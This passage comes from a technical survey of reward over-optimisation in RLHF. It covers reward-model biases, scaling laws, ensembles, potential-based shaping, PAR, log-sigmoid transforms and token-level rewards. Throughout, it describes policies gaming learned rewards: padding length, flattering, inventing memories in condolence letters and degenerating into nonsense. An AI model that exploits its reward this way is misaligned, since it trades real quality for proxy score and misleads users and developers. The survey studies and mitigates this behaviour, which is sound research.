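On hard RM-Bench pairs, this method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. The smaller model gained 2.6 points on RewardBench 2, but the larger one gained only 0.1. The weights have to be recalculated as the model learns, since calculating them only once before training lowered the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%. The method could also discard sincere preferences, because some raters do want bullet points. No policy was trained with these reward models, so it is unclear whether the gains would last under optimisation.

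An overlapping team did train policies. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave the network alone and edit only w, the weights of its last layer. They estimate a direction C in the hidden state that varies with a feature such as length, then subtract part of the score's dependence on it:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C$$

With λ = 1, the score no longer changes along C. The researchers set λ separately for each feature, limiting how much accuracy on ordinary comparisons could fall, and chose which features to edit for each new dataset. They then trained two policies, one with the original Mistral-7B reward model and one with the edited version. Both were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

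| Policy | Reward model | Words per response | Quality, 1–10 | Unnecessary length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 301 | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 291 | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

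The original reward model made Qwen's responses 21% longer and barely better. Editing prevented most of that increase in length without lowering quality for either policy. This is useful evidence because it comes from trained policies, but it covers one reward model and relies on one language model as the judge.

Oprea and Bâra (2026) take the opposite approach in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, giving the reward model length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt as extra inputs. On Anthropic's data, their best model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, and its ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it separates chosen from rejected responses, rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Explicit inputs make a bias easier to inspect, but they don't remove it. The gain is surprisingly large, given that chosen responses were only 16 characters longer than rejected ones on average and refusal rates were almost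 the same. Anthropic's researchers, who published the dataset in 2022, agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If the crowdworkers agreed with one another at that rate, no model could predict their individual votes with more than about 76% accuracy, so the result should be checked for leakage.

### The over-optimisation curve

A policy can exploit a shortcut while still improving in other ways, so over-optimisation begins only when a higher proxy reward no longer means better responses. Finding that point with people would take thousands of new judgements at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised policies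 against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result.

They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from n alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The gold score first rose and then fell. Taking the starting policy's score as zero, simple curves fitted the results:

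$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy eat into it. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

$$d_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad d_{\text{RL}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right)$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain falls to zero at d = 5. Reinforcement learning has its own coefficients, and if they were 0.5 and 0.2, the gain would peak at a divergence of about 20 and vanish at about 148. Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak.

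Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a divergence of only 1.8, so the best-of-16 test for RewardBench 2 applies little optimisation pressure. This may be one reason the test's results were so easy to predict.

Random errors alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the error makes up 30% of the variance. Responses that score 10 points above average are then, on average, 7 points better in true quality, and those that score 20 points above average are 14 points better. True quality therefore keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. The gold score falls only if the errors grow as the policy reaches unfamiliar text, such as a condolence letter full of stock phrases.

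Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The fall sometimes began before the end of the first pass through the data.

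*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the gold design for story writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. It labelled the training data for smaller judges, some of which reasoned before answering. During training, each policy wrote pairs of new stories, a smaller judge chose between them, and the policy was updated on these choices with DPO.

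Quality often peaked and then fell here too. One policy, trained with a specially trained reasoning judge, reached a gold rating of 803 but ended at 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. These are Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy.

The weakest KL penalty gave the best policy, with a peak rating of 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. This fits Gao's curve if those runs hadn't yet reached the point where more divergence does harm, but it means a strong penalty can do more harm than good. Policy size also seemed to affect when performance peaked. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev's 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, whereas Gao and colleagues had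 found that larger policies peaked at about the same divergence as smaller ones. The findings may be compatible because steps and divergence are different measures, but a stopping point that suits a small policy may be too late for a larger one.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Accuracy records only whether the scores are in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them. For a single prompt with average reward r̄, the gradient of the expected reward is

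$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],\qquad \|\nabla J\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|\nabla\log\pi(y)\|^2}$$

If all the responses the policy tends to write get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is then slow, however accurate the reward model is. Its experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the theory.

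Suppose a policy writes a poor answer 45% of the time, a decent one 45% and an excellent one 10%. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and 5. One reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 5, which reverses the poor and decent answers. If training adjusts the log-probabilities of the three answers directly, true quality initially rises about eight times as fast with the second model.

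Multiplying the first model's scores by ten would fix this prompt, but might make the gaps on other prompts far too large. GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores for each prompt, which avoids this problem but also magnifies differences that are only noise. A strong bias towards length also produces high variance, so high variance alone doesn't make a reward model good.

The variance depends on the policy's outputs, so the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues got worse results when the reward model and the policy had different origins, though they didn't test this explanation.

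Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges did not always train better policies. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but the judges that answered immediately trained policies with higher peaks in seven of eight settings. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Reward variance can't directly explain these results because the judges picked winners without giving scores. Accuracy on human-written stories may be a poor guide to accuracy on the policy's stories. However, the two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold judge also answered immediately, so it may have favoured policies whose judges worked the same way.

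A developer can check for both problems before a long training run by sampling several responses per prompt from the current policy, looking at the spread of their scores, and having people judge a few hundred pairs of these responses.

### Ensembles and weight averaging

A single reward model can be unreliable on unfamiliar text, so using several may be safer. An ensemble scores each response with several models and uses the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao's design with some labels deliberately wrong. Ensembles that used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty largely prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, but they also needed a small KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

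The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If M models have errors of variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

When the models' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging five models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. When ρ = 0.7, it cuts the variance only to 0.76 of the original, and a thousand models couldn't bring it below 0.7. If all five models learned to favour length from the same comparisons, they all overrate the same padded letter. Averaging their scores doesn't remove this shared error, and penalising disagreement has no effect because the models agree.

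Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models pretrained separately made better ensembles than models that differed only in fine-tuning, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Varying the comparison data, raters or base models should help more than adding another random seed.

Running five reward models also takes five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single network, which works when the models all started from the same pretrained model and their parameters remain close enough to combine. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues report that a summarisation policy trained with an averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. However, the common starting point makes the models more likely to share errors. Capping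 or flattening the highest scores is a separate protection that limits how much the policy can gain from any one error.

### Signs to watch during a run

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent win rate falls. At regular intervals during training, the policy should answer a fixed set of held-out prompts, and people or a separate judge should compare its answers with the reference policy's. Small samples can hide a decline, since it takes about 750 comparisons at each checkpoint to distinguish a 60% win rate from a 55% one. Saving the checkpoints lets the developer return to the one with the highest win rate.

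The judge used for evaluation has to make errors that are independent of the training judge's errors, and using a separate judge doesn't guarantee this. In two of the story-writing settings, the gold ratings implied that policies trained with quick judges should beat those trained with reasoning judges about 68% and 82% of the time. When a different judge, still from the Qwen family, compared them, the policies trained with quick judges won only 17 of 40 comparisons (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%).

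Growing response length is often an early sign of over-optimisation and is easy to plot, but a longer answer may also be more complete. Comparing win rates among responses of similar length helps to distinguish the two. In the BiasReducer runs, an increase of 57 words per response for a gain of only 0.05 in quality would have been a clear warning.

KL divergence grows in any run that changes the policy, and no fixed value indicates over-optimisation, because the divergence at which quality peaks depends on the reward model. The developer should compare divergence with the independent win rate. If divergence climbs steadily while the win rate stays flat, further training mostly adds risk. A sudden jump in both divergence and proxy reward often means that the policy has found a way to exploit the reward model.

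Somebody should also read the responses. When one of Raychev and colleagues' policies reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

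## Transforming the learned reward

When a policy exploits its reward model, a developer can fit a better model or change how training uses the scores of the existing one. Papers on RLHF call several different changes of this kind "reward shaping". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes adding a term to a reward from replacing the reward. Work on language models also uses the term for spreading the score of a finished response over its tokens.

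| Operation | What the policy receives | Effect on the responses to a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a term | The score plus another number | Their order can change |
| Transforming the score | An increasing function of the score | The order stays the same, but the gaps change |
| Spreading the score | Token rewards that add up to the score | The order and the gaps stay the same |

A well-known theorem guarantees that some added terms leave the goal of training unchanged, but papers sometimes rely on it where it doesn't apply.

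### The theorem about added terms

Designers first used reward shaping for tasks in which reward is rare. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for reaching a door and nothing before that. It may wander for thousands of steps before it learns anything, so the designer adds 0.1 points for every step towards the door. The robot can now earn more by stepping back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the door. Subtracting 0.1 points for every step away fixes this, because a walk that returns to its starting point then earns no extra points.

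Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the door. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under certain conditions, adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential and any environment. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of added term is safe in every environment, and they trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to terms of other forms.

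The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. The last term can affect which policy is best, but Φ(s₀) can't, because the policy doesn't choose the starting state s₀.

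According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), the final term vanishes if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If episodes end, every final state needs the same potential, normally zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that the optimal policy can otherwise change. Its own method still allows other final potentials because, with a final potential of zero, every failed episode gets the same total reward, however close it came to the goal. The method gives up the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy in order to learn faster. The potential must also stay fixed during training, unless the formula accounts for its changes.

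A potential works as a first guess about how promising each state is. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner whose value estimates start at the potential. Training therefore takes less time with a good guess and more with a bad one. The ideal guess is the expected total reward from each state under an optimal policy. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) explains that every state then has a value of zero after shaping, so the learner only has to learn the differences between actions.

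### What the theorem allows for text

A language model's state is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and each action adds a token. RLHF often uses no discounting, so γ is 1 and the extra reward over a whole response y to a prompt x is

$$\Phi(x,y)-\Phi(x)$$

This is the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt, Φ(x). All responses to a prompt share Φ(x), so it doesn't affect the best policy, like the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry score. But the policy chooses among finished responses, and each is a different final state, so the potential of the response can affect which policy is best.

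In the headache example, the reward model gave the careful answer 1.2 and the kind answer 0.4. Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0, the finished careful answer 0.5 and the kind one 1.5. Adding the change in potential to each reward gives 1.7 for the careful answer and 1.9 for the kind one, so training favours the answer that the reward model ranked lower.

The order of the responses and the gaps between their scores stay the same if every finished response to a prompt has the same potential. Only the distribution of credit among tokens changes. Suppose all finished answers have a potential of 0, and an unfinished answer's potential is its likely final score. This is 0.5 for the prompt alone and 0.7 once the careful answer has listed the urgent symptoms. The list receives a reward of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the last paragraph, with the warning about ibuprofen, receives 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The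 total is the original score of 1.2 minus the prompt's potential of 0.5. The policy is still trained toward the same goal but gets earlier information about which passages helped.

If the potential can vary between finished responses, their ranking may still stay the same, for example when the potential rises with the score. But the gaps between their scores change, which alters the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The potential form also no longer restricts the added score, because a designer can produce any f(x, y) by setting the potential to f(x, y) for each finished response and to zero everywhere else.

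### A claim of invariance that doesn't hold

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, claims that the theorem's guarantee covers a learned term added to the reward. Its method, MeRLa, trains a small network on preferred and rejected responses from 64 auxiliary tasks. A frozen copy of the reference policy turns a prompt and a response into numerical representations, which the network maps to one number. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's score plus 0.3 times that number.

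The preprint's proof sketch is correct that a sum of potential differences depends only on the first and last states. But for text, the last state is the response that the policy wrote. The sketch's conclusion that the sum doesn't depend on the policy is therefore wrong unless all finished responses have the same potential, which the method doesn't require.

Chu also trains the network with a "conservation loss", which penalises any difference between the network's output and the nearest sum of potential differences. The loss ended at 0.0034, which Chu treats as evidence that the order of responses hardly changes. But any added score can be written as a sum of potential differences if the final potentials can take any value, so even a loss of zero would prove nothing about the order. The sum in the preprint also lacks the factors γᵗ, so its terms don't cancel when γ is below 1.

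The network's main training loss rewards it for giving the preferred response a higher combined score than the rejected one. This encourages the network to reverse the order when the reward model ranks a pair wrongly. Correcting these mistakes may be useful, but it changes the goal of training, which the theorem was supposed to rule out.

With Llama 3 8B, Chu reports that MeRLa raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, from 84.3% to 90.8% when the policy was trained with GRPO. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.5% to 53.4%, with all figures averaged over three runs. The simplest explanation for these gains would be that the network acts as a second reward model with extra training data. Training the original reward model further on the same pairs would test this, but the preprint does not include that comparison.

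The preprint also claims that the method can't lower performance, whichever reward model is used. This wouldn't follow even if the invariance held, because the theorem concerns the best possible policy and training stops short of it. Benchmarks also measure something other than the reward. A developer who adds a learned term like this should test it for shortcuts and over-optimisation, as with any other reward model.

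### Why the size of the gaps matters

Transforming the score avoids the problem of reordering. If u is an increasing function of the score, the best response stays the best, and best-of-n sampling with a single reward model selects the same response as before. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can still produce a different policy, because the formula for the best policy depends on the gaps:

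$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_0)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives an example with β = 1. One response beats a good reference response 99% of the time, and another does so 99.9% of the time. Most readers would hardly notice the difference between the two. But their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3, so training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the winning probability, the odds are multiplied by only 1.01.

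A reward model also can't reliably distinguish a 99% response from a 99.9% one, since that would take many comparisons between responses of very similar quality. Raw scores therefore give the policy a strong incentive to pursue differences that may be errors. Transforming the scores with a function that flattens at the top weakens this incentive and leaves the policy more to gain from improving poor responses.

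### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two rules for such a function: it should have an upper and a lower limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the policy's response with one or more reference responses from the starting model:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y^{m}_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

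Here σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function and M is the number of references. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the new response to the corresponding reference. The table gives PAR's reward with one reference and the logarithm of that reward, the log-sigmoid.

| Score minus reference score | PAR | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −5.007 |
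| −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

With PAR, raising the score from 0 to 2 increases the reward by 0.381, while raising it from 5 to 10 increases the reward by only 0.007. If the raw score were used as the reward, the second increase would be 2.5 times as large as the first.

In the earlier letter example, training on raw scores with β = 0.1 raised the share of letters with an invented memory from 1% to more than 99%, because the reward model scored them one point above a plain letter. With PAR, the share rises only to about 9% if the plain letter scores the same as the reference response, and to 1.3% if both letters score three points higher. PAR still ranks the letter with the invented memory first, as any increasing function must, but it shrinks the difference in reward between the two letters. As with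 a larger β, a letter that deserved its extra point would also gain less.

Subtracting the reference score is necessary because the level of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary for each prompt. If all reasonable letters of condolence score about 6 and all reasonable answers about headaches score about −4, a plain sigmoid is almost flat at both scores, and the policy learns little about either kind of prompt. At the start of training, subtracting the score of a reference response brings both sets of scores near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, one reference response worked about as well as ten, while a sigmoid without a reference did much worse.

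### How PAR compared with other methods

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained it with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model's rankings matched about 70% of held-out comparisons. They used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to judge the policies' answers to AlpacaEval 2.0 against those of the starting model. The win rates are corrected for answer length.

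Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. Standardising subtracts a running mean and divides by the standard deviation, and clipping limits scores to within one standard deviation of the mean. The table also includes weight averaging, which changes the reward model instead of its scores.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Length relative to the starting model |
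|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardising | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Weight averaging | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

A win rate of 0.1% means that training on raw scores had ruined the policy. When a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote a meaningless string of technical and decorative words. But the comparison used the last checkpoint of each run, which favours methods that degrade less when trained for too long. Fu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best one. Its main benefit is to give developers more time to stop training before quality falls. In their runs, the reward also levelled off while the win rate was still high, which offers a simple signal for stopping.

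PAR's lead over min-max scaling is less certain. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so each win rate has a margin of error of about three points, and the table doesn't show variation between training runs. The abstract of an earlier version of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* reported a lead of at least five points over competing methods, compared with 3.8 points here. PAR held up better over a second pass through the data, during which the win rates of min-max scaling and weight averaging fell. This result fits the case for levelling off, since min-max scaling continues to credit every extra point of reward. Min-max scaling also has the problem that one extreme response can set the range and compress all the other scores.

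Some of PAR's benefit may come from the smaller scale of its rewards rather than the shape of the sigmoid. All the methods used a KL penalty weight of 0.005. At that weight, under the formula for the best policy, one extra point of raw score multiplies a response's odds by e²⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restrains training. The same penalty restrains training more under PAR because the rewards are smaller. In a separate test with raw scores, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, as did capping the reward. Finding the best penalty for each method would show how much the sigmoid's shape contributes.

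Comparing the reward model's predictions with the judge's verdicts gives better evidence for levelling off. The predicted chance of beating the reference matched the real win rate fairly well up to about 0.8, then became unreliable. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that point, the PAR reward can rise by at most 0.2, while raw scores can keep rising.

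### Why GRPO gains less from PAR

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come, and uses its predictions to identify which tokens did better than expected. Very large rewards make the critic's errors large, which makes the policy's updates erratic. PAR gives each response one reward between 0 and 1, so the variance of the total reward can't exceed 0.25, apart from the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues prove a limit of 1/(1 − γ)², but with their γ of 0.999 this is a million, which is too high to be useful.

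PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic, than with PPO. The experiments used four base models and Anthropic's helpfulness data, now with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on raw scores lowered its win rate from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. The same happened with PAR, but the win rate ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than PAR (84% versus 81%). With PPO, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero on raw scores but stayed stable with PAR.

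The effect may also be smaller because GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores for each prompt, which can undo the levelling off. Suppose three responses score 5, 7 and 9 points above the reference. Their PAR rewards are almost equal, between 0.993 and 0.9999. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, they become −1.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The raw scores would become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so GRPO updates the policy about as strongly in both cases.

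DPO matched or beat PAR in several of these experiments. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reached about 74%, while PAR with GRPO reached 62%. Two of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-5-nano's verdicts on PAR policies and agreed with about 75% of them, close to their 78% agreement with each other. They didn't check the verdicts on policies trained with raw scores.

### The log-sigmoid and combined rewards

Wang and colleagues derived their transformation from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference, and they want the policy to write the responses that the reference policy would write if it wrote only good ones. With β = 1, this means multiplying each response's original probability by its probability of being good. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies it by exp(u), so u has to be the logarithm of the probability of being good:

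$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the score that 85% of the starting policy's responses to the prompt fall below. For harmlessness, they used the score of a standard refusal, such as "I can't answer that".

The log-sigmoid and PAR both level off for good responses but treat bad ones differently. The rewards for responses 5 and 10 points below the reference differ by about 5 under the log-sigmoid but by only 0.007 under PAR. The log-sigmoid therefore gives a policy that writes terrible answers a strong signal to improve. But its rewards have no lower limit, so very bad responses can cause large errors in PPO's critic.

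Policies trained with the log-sigmoid outperformed those trained on raw scores at every measured distance from the starting policy, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted version of Google's PaLM 2. Policies trained on raw scores learned to write lists and to tell people to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both behaviors. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and using the log-sigmoid without a suitable reference made results worse.

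This seems to conflict with the 47.6% that Fu and colleagues report for the log-sigmoid, but both studies found the log-sigmoid better than raw scores. Wang and colleagues tried many KL penalties and compared policies that had moved equally far from the initial model, while Fu and colleagues used one penalty for every method. The models and data also differed, so Fu and colleagues' results don't show that PAR is better in general.

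The log-sigmoid is also useful for combining rewards. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of two transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good by both criteria. This assumes that the two judgements are independent for a given response.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, because the second response's very high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The chances of being good on both counts are 81% and about 45%, so the transformed reward favours the first response. When Wang and colleagues trained policies for both qualities, adding transformed rewards worked better than the best weighted sum of raw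 rewards. The transformation also improved best-of-n sampling, because with two rewards it can change which response ranks highest.

### Spreading one score over a response

A reward model normally gives a 300-token answer one number at the end, and the training algorithm has to work out which of the 300 choices deserved it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention to divide up that number. Attention weights are the proportions in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The method takes the weights from the last layer, averages them over its parallel parts and rescales them to add up to one over the response. Each token then gets

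$$r_t=b\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y)+(1-b)\,r(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]$$

where α_t is the weight on token t, T is the last token and b sets how much of the score to spread. If the careful headache answer scores 1.2, b is 1 and the warning about ibuprofen has 40% of the attention, the tokens in the warning share 0.48. Calculating the weights takes almost no extra computing, because the reward model already produces them.

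Chan and colleagues justify the method with the 1999 theorem, but in their basic version the final potential is the response's own score, which varies between responses. Each response's total is then twice its original score. This keeps the responses in the same order but doubles the differences between their scores, so the same KL penalty restrains the policy only half as much. In the formula above, the token rewards instead always add up to the original score, so without discounting the best policy stays the same, and the theorem isn't needed.

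The experiments compared this method with giving the score at the end and with spreading it evenly. The table shows the average reward during training, which is higher when a policy learns faster.

| Task | Policy | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
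| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention helped most with film reviews, where the policy matched ordinary training in less than half the steps. The difference for summaries is within the margin of error. In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly produced most of the gain, so having some reward at every token seems to have mattered more than which tokens got it. Longer film reviews gave a similar result. Ordinary training often failed when reviews had 140 to 160 tokens, while every method that rewarded individual tokens stayed stable.

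On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge preferred the dialogue policy trained with attention over the one trained with end scores 69.3% of the time. Chan and colleagues don't report a judged comparison with even spreading, so the role of attention in that result is unclear. They also warn that raising the proxy reward faster could worsen over-optimisation, though they saw no sign of this.

Attention weights show where a reward model gets its information, but not what raised the score. They are never negative, so when a response has a positive score, even a false sentence gets a positive reward if the model attends to it. *RED* (2024) instead gives each token the change it makes to the reward model's score, which can be negative. These changes add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. This is potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero, so it preserves the order of responses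 to the same prompt and the gaps between their scores. Its weakness is that it relies on scores for unfinished text, while an ordinary reward model learns only from finished responses.

*SCAR* (2025) divides an answer's score among its passages using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose an answer made up of a reassurance and a warning scores 1.2. The reassurance alone would score 0.2, the warning alone 0.6 and an empty answer 0. The reassurance adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it is added to the warning, so its share is the average, 0.4, and the warning's share is 0.8. This is a more principled measure of contribution than attention, but an exact calculation for ten passages needs scores for 1,024 combinations, many of which would read oddly.

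All three methods divide up a score that a reward model has already assigned. If the model does not detect the danger in the advice about ibuprofen, no way of dividing its score will penalise that sentence. *SCAR* cites earlier work in which people marked individual passages of a response, and the resulting rewards worked better than those based on judgements of whole responses. Marking passages takes raters longer, but it would let a doctor point out the one sentence that is wrong.

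## Updating the reward while the policy trains

As the policy trains, it produces responses unlike any that raters have judged, but the reward model still scores them. Rescaling those scores or spreading them over a response adds no information about what people want. Developers can instead change the reward during training by collecting new judgements, shifting the weights of several rewards as the policy progresses, or measuring how the reward affects their actual goal.

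### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

Suppose the quality of a condolence letter rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, following 4u − u², where u is the length in hundreds of words. The reward model can only change the score by a fixed number of points per hundred words. The starting policy writes letters of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model fitted to them adds about 2 points per hundred words. Training then lengthens the letters to about 300 words, where the best fit would be about −2 points, but the reward model still adds 2.

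More comparisons of short letters wouldn't help, because the reward model already fits them as well as it can. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that RLHF with a fixed reward model may not converge to the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training. The paper interprets over-optimisation as the combined result of the policy moving away from the responses that the raters judged and the reward model being unable to represent people's preferences exactly. Real reward models are large networks that can represent curves, but without long letters in the data, nothing determines how they score one. The Pong policy that learned to rally endlessly had the same problem, because its reward model had been trained only on early play.

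One way to correct the reward model without new labels is to refit it on the old comparisons, weighting each by how much more likely the current policy is than the original to write its two responses. The few long letters in the old data then count the most. But if 1% of 50,000 comparisons carry nearly all the weight, the developer effectively has only 500, and if the old data contain no long letters, reweighting can't help.

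### Retraining in rounds

The more reliable remedy is to ask people about the new responses. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the usual procedure. In each round, the developer updates the policy using all the judgements so far, generates a large batch of response pairs, and collects preferences on them. Updating after every comparison would keep the data more up to date, but updating a language model that often takes too much computation.

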